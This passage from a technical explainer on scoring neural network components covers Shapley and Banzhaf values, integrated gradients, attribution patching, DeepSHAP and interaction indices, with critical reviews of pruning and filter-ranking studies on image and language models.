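One experiment scored images from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs, in five runs that differed only in the random choices made during training. The average rank correlation between the runs' scores was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value.

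Wang and Jia explain this using the safety margin. Suppose that, at every coalition size, adding player i is better on average than adding player j by at least τ. The safety margin is the smallest error in the table of values that could reverse or erase their order, measured as the square root of the sum of squared errors over all coalitions. Wang and Jia prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of any index that averages marginal contributions with weights depending only on coalition size. This is because it weights all coalitions equally, so no small group of coalitions has an unusually large effect on the result. With 16 players, the safety margin is about 10 times that of leave-one-out for the Shapley value and 128 times for the Banzhaf value.

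The size of this advantage depends on the definition, which allows the whole error to fall on a few coalitions. If every measurement is instead accurate to within τ/2, all three methods keep the two players in the right order. Independent random noise is between these extremes. It averages out best when the weights are spread evenly, which favours the Banzhaf value, but the averaging covers only the measured coalitions.

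Ablation experiments have much less noise of this kind because they don't retrain the network. The same coalition, prompt and replacement values give essentially the same output every time. Noise enters when the experimenter uses a new batch of prompts or new resampled activations for each measurement. Using the same ones throughout removes this noise but makes the scores specific to those choices. The correlation of 0.856 therefore cannot be assumed to hold for rankings of heads or filters.

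A stable ranking isn't necessarily more useful. When Wang and Jia used the scores to find mislabelled training examples in 13 datasets, the Banzhaf value did best in six and the Shapley value in three.

Estimators also differ in how much noise affects them. Liu and colleagues added random noise to each measurement and found that it affected the simple method for Banzhaf values most, since every marginal contribution is a difference between two noisy numbers. Kernel Banzhaf was the most accurate at low noise levels and about as accurate as sample reuse at high ones.

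### Errors in rankings and errors in magnitudes

A researcher choosing 30 filters to inspect needs the ranking to be correct only near the 30th place. If every estimate is within ε of its true value, any two components whose true scores differ by more than 2ε are ranked correctly. With ε = 0.05, components with true scores of 0.30 and 0.05 are ranked correctly, but those with scores of 0.30 and 0.22 may not be. Errors that shift every score by the same constant or multiply every score by the same positive factor do not change the ranking.

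The claim that a head supplies 12 per cent of a logit difference is about magnitude, so a constant shift in the estimated scores would make it wrong. Supporting the claim requires a margin of error for that head's score and an estimate of any bias, including bias from truncation.

The error measures in published comparisons depend mostly on the largest scores. Suppose one component has a true score of 1, fifty have 0.01 and another fifty have 0. An estimator that gets the first one right but swaps the scores of the two groups has a relative squared error of only about 0.01, close to the median for Leverage SHAP on the crime dataset. Its scores also add up to the correct total. The estimate identifies the main component but ranks the fifty components that contribute nothing above the fifty that contribute a little.

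A quick check is to split the sampled orders or coalitions in half, compute the scores from each half and compare them. Large differences in the scores mean that the magnitudes need more sampling, and changes in rank show which parts of the ranking are unreliable. The comparison can't reveal truncation bias, because that bias is the same in both halves.

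## Gradient-based and structural shortcuts

Sampling runs the network on many coalitions and uses only the results. But anyone who can ablate a component can also compute the gradient, the rate at which the readout changes as each activation changes slightly. One backward pass, which works from the output back to the input, computes the gradient for every component at once. Several methods compute scores from gradients or from the structure of the layers, without sampling coalitions. They are fast partly because many of them solve a different game from the one defined by ablating coalitions.

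Researchers designed most of these methods for input features. They work the same way on components if we treat the activations at some layer as the inputs to the rest of the network. The *baseline* is the value that stands for "off".

### Linear functions

Suppose f(x) = c + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Changing component i from its baseline x′ᵢ to xᵢ adds wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) to the output, regardless of the other components' values, so this number is its Shapley value, its Banzhaf value and its leave-one-out effect.

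Gradient times input multiplies the gradient for each component by the difference between the component's value and its baseline, and the baseline is usually zero. For a linear function, the gradient with respect to component i is wᵢ everywhere, so the result is again wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Integrated gradients first averages the gradient over several points, but gives the same result here because the gradient is constant. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) states this equivalence for linear models with a zero baseline.

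*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines v(S) for SHAP as the model's expected prediction given the values of the features in S. If the features are independent, a linear model's SHAP scores are wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), the same formula with the average as the baseline. If they are correlated, the formula can fail. Suppose the model outputs x₁ and doesn't use x₂, but x₂ always equals x₁. Knowing either one is enough to predict the output, so each gets half the score. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) reports the same problem in a linear model of diabetes progression, where all seven of the variables the model didn't use, out of ten, got nonzero scores.

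Networks are nonlinear, and a gradient describes a network's behaviour only near the current activation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The gradient at 2 is therefore zero, so the only input gets a score of zero even though changing it from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1.

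### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients fixes this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + t(x − x′)] dt

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average slope is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1. With several components, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), because together they account for every small change in f along the line.

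In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate the integral, regardless of the number of components. By comparison, evaluating one random order of the 10,000 pixels in a small image takes about 10,000 forward passes.

Integrated gradients computes the Aumann–Shapley value, which Robert Aumann and Shapley developed for games with so many players that each one is negligible. Sundararajan and Najmi explain the connection by dividing each component's move from baseline to input into m equal steps and treating each step as a player in an ordinary Shapley game. When m is large, taking the steps in random order moves all the components at nearly the same rate, so the path stays close to the straight line from baseline to input. For smooth functions, the sum of the Shapley values of a component's steps approaches its integrated gradient as m grows.

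The ordinary Shapley value is also an average slope along a diagonal, but it is the slope of the multilinear extension, where a coordinate of 0.5 means that a component is fully on half the time and off otherwise. In integrated gradients, 0.5 means that the component's activation is halfway between its baseline and original values. The two methods agree whenever f is linear in each component separately, as in x₁x₂.

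### One function, several scores

The function f(x, y) = xy² is not linear in y. Its output rises from 0 at (0, 0) to 1 at (1, 1).

| Method | Score of x | Score of y | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-off Shapley | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 2 |

For f(x, y) = xy² with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), x and y split the output equally in the on-off game because neither variable has any effect without the other. Integrated gradients averages the gradients along the line of points (t, t) from the baseline to the input. The gradient is y² = t² for x and 2xy = 2t² for y, and these average 1/3 and 2/3. Gradient times input uses only the gradients at the input, which are 1 and 2.

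Dividing each variable into m steps turns the first row into the second as m grows. The score of x is (2m + 1)/(6m), which is 1/2 for one step, 5/12 for two, 0.35 for ten and 1/3 in the limit. y ends up with more because the function uses it twice. If the two factors of y in x · y · y were separate players, an ordinary Shapley calculation would give each of the three factors 1/3.

The more useful answer depends on the intervention. Removing either variable entirely makes the output zero, so the on-off scores are equal. Halving x halves the output, while halving y cuts it to a quarter, and integrated gradients reflects this difference.

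Infinitely many methods satisfy Shapley's axioms when activations can vary continuously, so the axioms alone don't determine which method to use. Sundararajan and Najmi add further conditions that uniquely identify integrated gradients and on-off Shapley. One condition for integrated gradients is proportionality, which requires the scores to be proportional to the inputs when f depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero. For on-off Shapley, the added condition is monotonicity, which requires that if increasing an input never lowers f, increasing that input never lowers its score.

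Integrated gradients violates monotonicity for the minimum of two numbers. With a zero baseline and inputs 1 and 3, it gives the whole output of 1 to the first input, because that input is the smaller one all along the line. Raising the first input to 4 makes the second one smaller, and the first input's score falls to 0. Its on-off Shapley value rises from 1/2 to 3/2. (For inputs 5 and 1, Sundararajan and Najmi print on-off scores of 2.5 and −1.5. These should be 1/2 each, since either input alone leaves the minimum at 0.)

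Integrated gradients also depends on how the output behaves when components are partly on, which the on-off game leaves out. In the earlier game with one essential component a and two substitutes b and c, the output could be a(b + c − bc) or a · min(b + c, 1). Both functions give the same value for every coalition, so both have Shapley values of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 for a, b and c. Integrated gradients gives those scores for the first function, but 3/4, 1/8 and 1/8 for the second.

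Integrated gradients can miss components that cancel each other. *Shapley Interpretation and Activation in Neural Networks* (Li and Cui, 2019) describes a ReLU neuron with a bias of −1 and three inputs that contribute −1, 4 and −3. The inputs sum to zero, so the negative bias keeps the neuron off. Scaling the inputs up together from zero leaves their sum at zero, so the neuron stays off and every integrated gradient is zero. But some coalitions of inputs turn the neuron on, and the Shapley values computed by switching inputs on and off are −1/6, 4/3 and −7/6.

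### Attribution patching

Attribution patching is a fast way to estimate what would happen if an experimenter replaced a component's activation aᵢ with a value aᵢ′ from another run. The estimate of the leave-one-out effect is

(aᵢ − aᵢ′) · (gradient of the readout with respect to aᵢ in the intact network)

This is gradient times input with the replacement as the baseline. Two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass are enough to score every component. Scoring SAE features adds little computation. If g is the gradient at the layer where the SAE reads its activations, the gradient for feature j's coefficient aⱼ is g·uⱼ, where uⱼ is the feature's direction. The feature's score is (aⱼ − aⱼ′)(g·uⱼ), so one backward pass is enough to score thousands of features.

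The method is exact if the readout is linear in the component being replaced. Otherwise it can be wrong even about the leave-one-out effect. In xy², removing y lowers the output by 1, but the method estimates 2. In the flat example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the estimate is 0 even though removing x lowers the output by 1. The readout also has to be smooth, which rules out accuracy on a fixed set of prompts. Accuracy doesn't change when the component changes by a small enough amount, except exactly at a tie, so its gradient is useless. Researchers need something like a logit difference instead.

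Even a correct estimate misses redundant components, as leave-one-out does. If two heads have activations a = b = 1 and the output is min(a + b, 1), each head gets a score of 0.

The integrated-gradients variant averages the gradient over several points between the replacement and the original activation. The result depends on which activations move. If one SAE feature moves while everything else at its layer keeps its original value, the average slope times the distance equals the leave-one-out effect, apart from error in approximating the integral. This needs separate passes for each feature. Moving all the features at one layer together takes much less compute, because they share the same passes, but it gives their Aumann–Shapley values instead. For the two redundant heads, moving one at a time gives each head 0, while moving both together gives each 1/2, the same as its Shapley value.

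As with the scores of connections along a path, adding up scores from different layers counts the same signal more than once.

### DeepSHAP

DeepSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, breaks the network into small pieces whose Shapley values are easy to compute. It builds on an earlier method, DeepLIFT, and works backward from the output:

1. Run the network on the input and on a reference input, and record the difference in every activation.
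2. For each piece, such as a weighted sum or a ReLU, compute the Shapley value of each of its inputs.
3. Divide each value by that input's difference from the reference. The result is a multiplier, a kind of average slope.
4. Multiply the multipliers along each path from an input to the output, add up the paths, and multiply by the input's difference from the reference.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components*, show that propagating Shapley values from component to component is exact for a fully linear network. With nonlinear components, it can be wrong even for a single neuron. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives contributions of 3 and −1, and the reference for both is 0. The output is 2. The simplest version, the Rescale rule, treats the sum and the ReLU as separate components and gives scores of 3 and −1, but the exact Shapley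 values for the whole neuron are 2.5 and −0.5. A slower version, RevealCancel, puts positive and negative contributions in separate groups and computes the exact Shapley values of the two groups, which gives the correct scores in this case.

For one neuron, the Rescale rule gives the same scores as integrated gradients. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) applies integrated gradients to individual neurons inside transformers, dividing each neuron's activation among the words whose information reached it. The payoff in this game is the neuron's activation, so a high score needn't mean a large effect on the model's prediction.

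Computing exact Shapley values for each component of a network doesn't guarantee exact values for the whole network. For the product of three inputs, all equal to 1 with a reference of 0, each input has a Shapley value of 1/3 by symmetry. If the network computes x₁x₂ first and then multiplies by x₃, DeepSHAP splits the output equally between x₃ and the product x₁x₂, then splits the product's half equally between x₁ and x₂. This gives x₁, x₂ and x₃ scores of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that computing x₂x₃ first would give the 1/2 to x₁ instead, even though the function is the same. Both sets of scores have the correct sum, so checking it wouldn't reveal the error.

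The choice of reference is another source of error. The original method used a single reference, the average input. Chen and colleagues prove that the right way to use several references is to compute scores against each one and average them. When they used an all-black reference with an image classifier, dark regions got low scores because a black pixel doesn't differ from the reference. Averaging over 1,000 references removed this bias.

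Ancona and colleagues tested several shortcuts against exact Shapley values on a network with 18 inputs that predicts the severity of Parkinson's disease. Computing the exact values took 262,144 evaluations for each of 100 test samples. Their method, DASP, was more accurate than integrated gradients, both DeepLIFT rules and leave-one-out. For each coalition size, DASP approximates the sum entering each first-layer neuron by a normal distribution, then passes the mean and variance through the rest of the network. It estimates the ordinary on-off Shapley value, but treats the neurons in a layer as statistically independent, so more computation cannot remove all the error. Sampling needed many more evaluations to match DASP's accuracy, but exceeded it when given enough.

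### Attention flow

*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* avoids approximation by choosing a game whose Shapley values are easy to compute. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky compute the maximum flow through the network of attention weights once, with every player present, and define v(S) as the flow that remains when only the players in S may carry it. If all the players are in one layer, no flow passes from one to another, so blocking a player removes only the flow leaving it. Its marginal contribution is therefore the same in every coalition, and its Shapley value, which averages those contributions, equals the flow leaving it.

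The proof works because flow is not rerouted when a player is removed. If the maximum flow were recomputed after each removal, some of the lost flow could pass through other players, and a player's marginal contribution would then depend on which players remained.

The game is additive, so the leave-one-out effects are also the Shapley values. This contradicts another claim in the same paper, that leave-one-out effects cannot be Shapley values except in a degenerate case. Any list of numbers is the list of Shapley values for some game, because v(S) can be defined as the sum of the numbers assigned to the members of S. Proving that a score is a Shapley value is therefore informative only if the game itself is informative.

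Here the value is the amount of flow through attention weights. The calculation leaves out the information that attention moves and what later layers do with it, so a word can have a large attention flow without affecting the answer. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that total flow doesn't measure whether a prediction is correct, but suggest it reflects the model's confidence.

*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* accounts for the model's output by multiplying each attention weight by the output's gradient with respect to that weight, with negative gradients set to zero. In one version, a coalition's value is the sum of these products for its words, averaged over layers and heads. This game is additive, so a word's Shapley value is its own term in the sum. The paper states that these scores describe the model only as well as the substitute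 game does.

### A game played backward

Gradients also have an exact interpretation in a game without coalitions. *Playing the network backward* (Zimmermann, Berend et al., 2026) describes a game between two opponents that starts at the output of a ReLU network and moves back towards the input. At each neuron, the player whose turn it is either stops or continues. If play continues, it moves to one of the neuron's inputs at random, favouring large weights, and a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. When both play optimally, the gradient for an input is the weighted number of visits to it on one player's turn minus the weighted number on the other's.

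The neurons in this game are positions rather than players, and they are never switched off. *Playing the Network Backward* describes SHAP as a distinct, complementary game that measures what input features contribute relative to a baseline, while the backward game traces how credit travels through the network. The game interpretation therefore doesn't give gradients the Shapley value's guarantees, such as scores that add up to the change in output.

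Zimmermann and colleagues also compared trained networks with copies whose weights they had progressively randomised. The routes taken in the backward game differed between the two even where the pixel maps of the final scores remained similar, so similar scores can come from very different calculations.

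## What the scores found in neurons, filters and attention heads

Researchers usually test a ranking of components by removing those with the highest scores to see how quickly the network fails, or those with the lowest scores to see whether it keeps working. With thousands of filters, this is nearly the only check available, because nobody can compute the exact scores. To justify its extra computation, a Shapley or Banzhaf ranking also has to outperform rankings of the same components that require less.

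### Swings in a network with 22 inputs

Kulynych and Troncoso (2017), in *Feature importance scores and lossless feature pruning using Banzhaf power indices*, counted swings in a small neural network, with its inputs as the players. The network used 22 binary inputs describing a heart scan and one hidden layer of 20 neurons to sort scans into two classes. They trained it on 187 scans, and it classified 86 per cent of another 80 correctly. Because the inputs are binary, each coalition is a possible set of input values, so they didn't need to choose replacement values.

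An input's score on their index is the share of settings of the other 21 inputs in which changing that input changes the class. Unlike the Banzhaf value, the index counts changes in both directions as positive, so an input that turns a no into a yes as often as a yes into a no has a Banzhaf value of zero but can score highly on the index. Because opposite changes don't cancel, an input that scores zero never changes the class. Deleting it leaves every classification the same, although the network's confidence may change. The same is true of deleting all such inputs at once. Zero leave-one-out effects don't guarantee this, as in the example of the two interchangeable heads.

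Kulynych and Troncoso calculated the index exactly, over all 4.2 million possible combinations of input values, and again over only the 267 scans in the dataset. The two versions agreed on some of the highest- and lowest-scoring inputs, but the data-based version gave a high score to input 10, which a simpler sparse logistic regression model had dropped. On this network, the exact index nearly matched the average size of the gradient over the dataset, which takes only 267 backward passes to compute. The choice of coalitions therefore affected the scores, but the study doesn't establish which choice is right, because Kulynych and Troncoso didn't remove inputs to test which ranking was better.

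### Thirty filters in Inception-v3

Three years later, Ghorbani and Zou scored all 17,216 filters of Inception-v3 by their contribution to accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. To remove a filter, they replaced its output with its average activation. They estimated the scores on half of the 50,000 validation images and tested the ranking on the other half.

| Filters removed | Accuracy |
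|---|---|
| none | 74% |
| 20 at random | no change |
| top 10 | 38% |
| top 20 | 8% |
| top 30 | about chance |

Many of the top 100 filters are in the early layers, where they respond to simple properties such as dark colours or vertical stripes. The important filters in later layers respond to more complex properties, such as how crowded or colourful a scene is. Since every later layer depends on the early ones, a stricter control would draw the 20 random filters from the same layers as the top 20.

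The main comparison was with neuron conductance, which extends integrated gradients to neurons. Its ranking required removing about twice as many filters as the Shapley ranking to reduce accuracy to chance. Conductance took 19 hours and the Shapley calculation took 21 on the same cluster, so the better ranking took little extra time here. The comparison wasn't quite even, though, because conductance used 100 images and the Shapley calculation drew its batches from 25,000. Leave-one-out would need only about 17,000 passes, at least 260 times fewer than the Shapley calculation, but Ghorbani and Zou compare the two methods only for single classes.

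They also tested whether a more redundant network would depend on so few filters. They trained a second version of SqueezeNet, their face classifier, with dropout, which switches off each filter with probability one half during training. The scores clustered more tightly around zero, and the network kept working after almost half of its filters were removed, starting with the lowest-scoring. Removing the 30 highest-scoring filters still destroyed its performance. This evidence is useful because dropout trains a network on coalitions of about half its filters, which an ordinary network never encounters in training.

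### What a removal test can show

The fall from 74 to 8 per cent shows that Inception-v3 needs something in the set of 20 filters, but not that it needs every filter or that the first deserves more credit than the twentieth. Shuffling the scores within the set would give the same result. In the earlier game where a, b and c together add 12 points, removing any one of them loses the same 12 points as removing all three.

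Ranking components by Shapley value doesn't always give the best order for removing them. A component's leave-one-out effect, the drop in score when only that component is removed, gives some information about that order. Suppose heads A and B are interchangeable and supply 40 points as long as either is on, while head C always adds 15. The Shapley values of A, B and C are 20, 20 and 15, and their leave-one-out effects are 0, 0 and 15. Removing C first, because it has the lowest Shapley value, loses 15 points, while removing A or B first loses none.

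| Heads removed | Points lost, leave-one-out ranking | Points lost, Shapley ranking |
|---|---|---|
| highest | 15 | 0 |
| two highest | 15 | 40 |
| lowest | 0 | 15 |
| two lowest | 40 | 15 |

With a good ranking, the network should lose many points in the top two rows and few in the bottom two. Leave-one-out does better when one head is removed, and Shapley does better when two are removed, although both sets of scores are exactly right by their own definitions. A removal test therefore measures how useful a ranking is for removing a certain number of components, but it can't establish that the scores divide the credit correctly.

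Another way to handle redundancy is to rescore the heads after each removal. Removing A raises B's leave-one-out effect from 0 to 40, so C is the next head to remove. This order loses nothing after one removal and 15 points after two, matching the better ranking in each of the bottom rows.

### Filters behind one class, a bias and an attack

Ghorbani and Zou then looked for filters with narrower roles by scoring how much each filter contributed to recall for a given class, the share of images in that class that the network labels correctly. They did this for four classes, including zebras and dumbbells, and excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. For each class, removing the 40 highest-scoring filters that remained sharply reduced recall. Overall accuracy stayed intact, which was already likely because of the exclusion.

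The Shapley ranking was more effective than rankings by the size of a filter's weights, the size of its response or its leave-one-out effect. For carousels, removing the top 10 filters reduced recall to 20 per cent and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8 per cent, compared with 64 and 40 per cent when the filters were ranked by conductance. With only 25 test images per class, 8 per cent is two images. Among the important filters for dumbbells, one responded to dumbbells and another to people with visible arms, probably because dumbbells and arms often appear together in photographs.

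The bias experiment again used SqueezeNet, the gender classifier. On PPB, a test set with equal numbers of Black and white women and men, it classified only 54.7 per cent of Black women correctly. Each filter was scored by its contribution to accuracy on half of PPB. Removing the filters with the most negative scores raised accuracy for Black women to 81.9 per cent on the other half. Accuracy on celebrity photographs like those in the training data fell slightly, but average accuracy rose from 84.9 to 91.7 per cent. Choosing filters by conductance instead raised the average to 88.7 per cent and required removing 105 filters, many more than with Shapley values.

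If the four groups are the same size, the gain of 27.2 points for Black women accounts for the whole rise of 6.8 points in the average. White women gained too, so accuracy for men probably fell. The scores measured each filter's effect on accuracy on PPB rather than on the gap between groups, so a filter with a negative score causes mistakes on these photographs, regardless of which group the person belongs to.

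The last experiment concerned adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes to an image so that a network mislabels it. It scored each filter by its contribution to the attack's success rate minus accuracy on unaltered images. Removing the top 16 filters from Inception-v3 cut the success rate from nearly 100 per cent to 0.1 per cent, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 74 to 67 per cent. Choosing filters by conductance meant removing 20 for the same protection, which left accuracy at 53.2 per cent.

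Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that an attacker can still fool the repaired network by designing new changes for it. The original attack targeted the intact network, so almost any alteration to the network might have made that attack less effective. Better evidence for the repair is that attacks designed on other architectures also became less successful, by 37 per cent on average.

### Attention heads that do harm

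Pruning removes parts of a network, usually to make it smaller or faster, so it depends on identifying the lowest-ranked parts. *Shapley Value as Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning* (2020) compared the Shapley value with four common heuristics for pruning whole units. Shapley pruning caused less initial harm and preserved more of the network's performance. The paper also emphasises the sign of a score, because ranking by magnitude alone can't separate harmful components from useful ones.

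Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, used the sign of Shapley values to find attention heads that hurt a multilingual model, XLM-R. They fine-tuned the model on English examples only, then scored its 144 heads separately for each language by their effect on accuracy over 512 examples. They turned heads off in random orders by setting their outputs to zero, and stopped each order once fewer than half of the heads remained. They then removed every head whose score had a confidence interval entirely below zero, without changing any weights.

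The two tasks were deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (XNLI), and labeling parts of speech. The table compares three ways of removing the same number of heads: by Shapley ranking, at random, and by a gradient-based ranking that Paul Michel and colleagues published in 2019.

| Ranking | XNLI, average change over 15 languages | Parts of speech in Chinese, change |
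|---|---|---|
| Shapley | +1.6 points | +12.4 points |
| Gradient | +0.4 | −1.3 |
| Random | −3.5 | +5.1 |

The XNLI result is the more convincing of the two. Removing only four to nine heads raised accuracy in every language. In the second task, the large gain in Chinese came from removing 18 heads, but removing 18 at random produced about two fifths of that gain, so a large part of it didn't depend on which heads were removed. In seven of that task's 13 languages, no head had a clearly negative score, so nothing changed.

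The fifth head in layer six had a positive score for Swahili and strongly negative scores for the other 14 languages. Held and Yang found a Swahili example in which it connected the endings of two forms of the verb "to live". They suggest that the head captures an uncommon Swahili pattern and adds noise in other languages. But when they removed the heads that were harmful in English, Swahili accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. The evidence that the head harms other languages is much stronger than the evidence that it helps Swahili.

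The calculation took several days on one graphics processor, about 100 times as much computation as the gradient ranking. Much of this was unnecessary for XNLI, because removing the heads that were harmful in English gave the same average gain across the 15 languages as scoring each language separately. For part-of-speech tagging, English had no harmful heads, so this shortcut would have missed the improvements in other languages. Held and Yang didn't compare the scores with leave-one-out, which also distinguishes helpful heads from harmful ones and needs only 145 evaluations per language.

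When heads were removed one by one in ranked order, the Shapley ranking beat the gradient ranking by 0.6 points on average across all pruning levels. Its lead reached 12.2 points with 56 per cent of the heads removed, but the gradient ranking did better once more than 80 per cent were removed, when neither model was much better than guessing. Plain permutation sampling did 1.6 points worse on average than the version that stopped after removing half the heads. Stopping early biases the scores towards a head's effect in a nearly intact network. That may suit pruning better than the unbiased value, but the plain estimates may also have been noisier.

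Two papers from 2026 use much cheaper scores for heads. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy*, in which the value of a set of heads is the variety of its attention patterns, keeps only the dividends of single heads and pairs:

φᵢ ≈ D({i}) + ½ Σ D({i, j})

Here Σ sums over the other heads j. The Shapley and Banzhaf rules divide pairwise interactions in the same way, so the formula approximates both. For a layer of 12 heads, it requires 78 measurements instead of 4,096, but it omits any interaction among three or more heads.

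*Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) masks one attention head at a time in Llama-3 and Mistral and measures the increase in the model's loss. In Llama-3, a few heads in the first three layers, layers 11 to 14 and the last two layers had by far the largest effects, while most heads in layers 15 to 27 had almost none. Masking a head sometimes caused an enormous loss on a few examples, so the method takes the median over examples, which made the ranking more stable. Shapley values computed from average loss have the same problem, because a few extreme prompts can dominate every marginal contribution.

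### Layers of language models

Scoring layers takes less computation than scoring heads because a language model has far fewer layers. Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, scored the layers of two Llama 3 models and of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, by their contribution to accuracy on six question-answering datasets. Each attention layer and each layer of neurons or experts was a separate player. They switched a layer off by skipping its update, which left the residual stream unchanged.

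The top three layers received 29 per cent of the total score in the smaller Llama model and about 37 per cent in the other two models. These layers always included the first attention layer and the first layer of neurons or experts. Removing a single top layer lowered accuracy by 23.5 to 36.7 points on average, compared with 0.9 to 1.6 points for any other layer. When a top layer was removed, accuracy often fell to chance in the Llama models but usually stayed somewhat above it in Mixtral.

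These scores are close to leave-one-out scores by construction, because Zhang and colleagues removed at most four layers at once, all of them neighbours. This restriction can change the order of the scores, although they say that it only inflates them. In the game with heads A, B and C, an experimenter who never removed A and B together would rank C first, whereas the Shapley value ranks it last. Two distant layers that can replace each other would likewise both look dispensable, because they are never removed together. For a model with 64 layers, the method takes about 250 evaluations and leave-one-out takes 65. Removing single layers picked out the same important ones, so the extra evaluations added little to the main finding.

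Zhang and colleagues suggest that the collapse happens because the first layers prepare the input for all later layers. But it could also be spoofing, since skipping the first layer gives later layers a residual stream unlike any in training.

Later work has used layer scores mainly for compression. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses each layer's approximate Shapley value to decide how much of that layer to prune, with a sliding window to reduce the number of coalitions. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) uses a surrogate model to help estimate the layers' contributions, and compares the result with several methods that need less computation. One of these, ShortGPT, gives a low score to a block whose output closely resembles its input. Another, SLEB, rescores the blocks after each removal, as in the example with A, B and C, but the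 pruned models still lose noticeable performance at high pruning rates.

### Freezing filters in continual learning

Continual learning means training one network on a series of tasks, and training on a new task often overwrites weights needed for an earlier one. In *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026) use Shapley values to decide which weights to protect. After each task, they score the filters of ResNet-18, an image classifier, by their contribution to accuracy on that task, and freeze the highest-scoring ones. The network can still use the frozen filters for later tasks, but training no longer changes them.

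They divided ImageNet into ten tasks and compared the method with others that store no old images. When the network was given the task each test image came from, the method reached 57.8 per cent accuracy. NFL+, which freezes parameters without ranking them, reached 51.4 per cent, and WSN, which learns a separate subnetwork for each task, reached 48.7 per cent.

Without task labels, the Shapley method reaches 41.3 per cent accuracy in the main results and NFL+ reaches 38.4 per cent. But the paper's efficiency comparison lists 39.4 per cent for the Shapley method, which is also the average of its accuracies on the ten individual tasks. Its lead is therefore probably about 1 point, much less than the 3.85-point standard deviation of NFL+'s results across runs.

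The figures for forgetting are also inconsistent. On CIFAR-100, a smaller set of images, Vahedifar and colleagues report almost no forgetting of old tasks when the network has no task labels. Yet accuracy on the first task falls from 90.0 to 33.5 per cent by the end, and the average fall over the first nine tasks is about 30 points. With task labels, the method shows no forgetting, but the same is true of WSN, which also freezes what it has learned.

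Vahedifar and colleagues attribute their method's lead over WSN to the Shapley ranking, but the methods also differ in that WSN selects individual weights and theirs selects whole filters. Isolating the ranking's effect would require comparing it with leave-one-out scores, weight sizes or a random choice of filters under the same freezing scheme.

Computing the scores took 11.7 of the 62 minutes of training on CIFAR-100. Without truncation or the bandit algorithm, permutation sampling extended the whole run to 97 minutes and raised accuracy only from 54.70 to 54.92 per cent, although it more than halved the variation in the scores between runs. Either the faster estimates already identify the right filters, or it doesn't matter much which filters the method freezes.

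## Interactions that single scores leave out

Anyone who prunes a network by removing several low-scoring components at once assumes that the components' effects add up. A list of scores is a first-order summary of the game, meaning that it gives each component one number and predicts a coalition's value by adding the numbers of its members. With 16 components, 16 scores stand in for 65,536 coalition values. Even with two components, very different games can have the same scores:

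| Game | v(∅) | v({a}) | v({b}) | v({a, b}) | Shapley and Banzhaf values of a, b | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate effects | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 |
| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | −1 |
| Must match | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 2 |

The first three games have the same scores, but removing one component from the intact network halves the output in the first game, reduces it to zero in the second and leaves it unchanged in the third. The last row is like Ghorbani and Zou's pair of neurons that help when both are on or both are off. Turning on either neuron adds 1 if the other is on and subtracts 1 if it is off, so both neurons score zero even though together they completely determine the readout.

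### Pairwise interaction indices

The last column of the table measures how much the marginal contribution of one component changes when the other is turned on. For components i and j and any coalition S of the others, it is

Δᵢⱼ(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

An interaction is positive when the two components have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and negative when the combined effect is smaller because they overlap or interfere with each other.

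In a larger game, a pair has one interaction for each of the 2ⁿ⁻² coalitions of the other components, so an index again has to average them. The Banzhaf interaction index weights all these coalitions equally. The Shapley interaction index gives each coalition size from 0 to n − 2 the same total weight, 1/(n − 1), and splits it equally among the coalitions of that size.

In the earlier game with one essential component a and two substitutes b and c, the interaction between b and c is 0 when a is off and −1 when a is on, so both indices give −1/2. The pairs {a, b} and {a, c} each have an interaction of 1/2. The Shapley values of b and c, 1/6 each, would also fit two minor components with separate effects, but the negative interaction shows that b and c are substitutes.

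The two interaction indices agree in games of up to three components but can differ in larger ones. A dividend D(T) adds D(T)/(|T| − 1) to the Shapley interaction of every pair inside T, and D(T)/2^(|T| − 2) to the Banzhaf interaction. If an output appears only when ten heads are all on, each pair of heads has a Shapley interaction of 1/9 and a Banzhaf interaction of 1/256.

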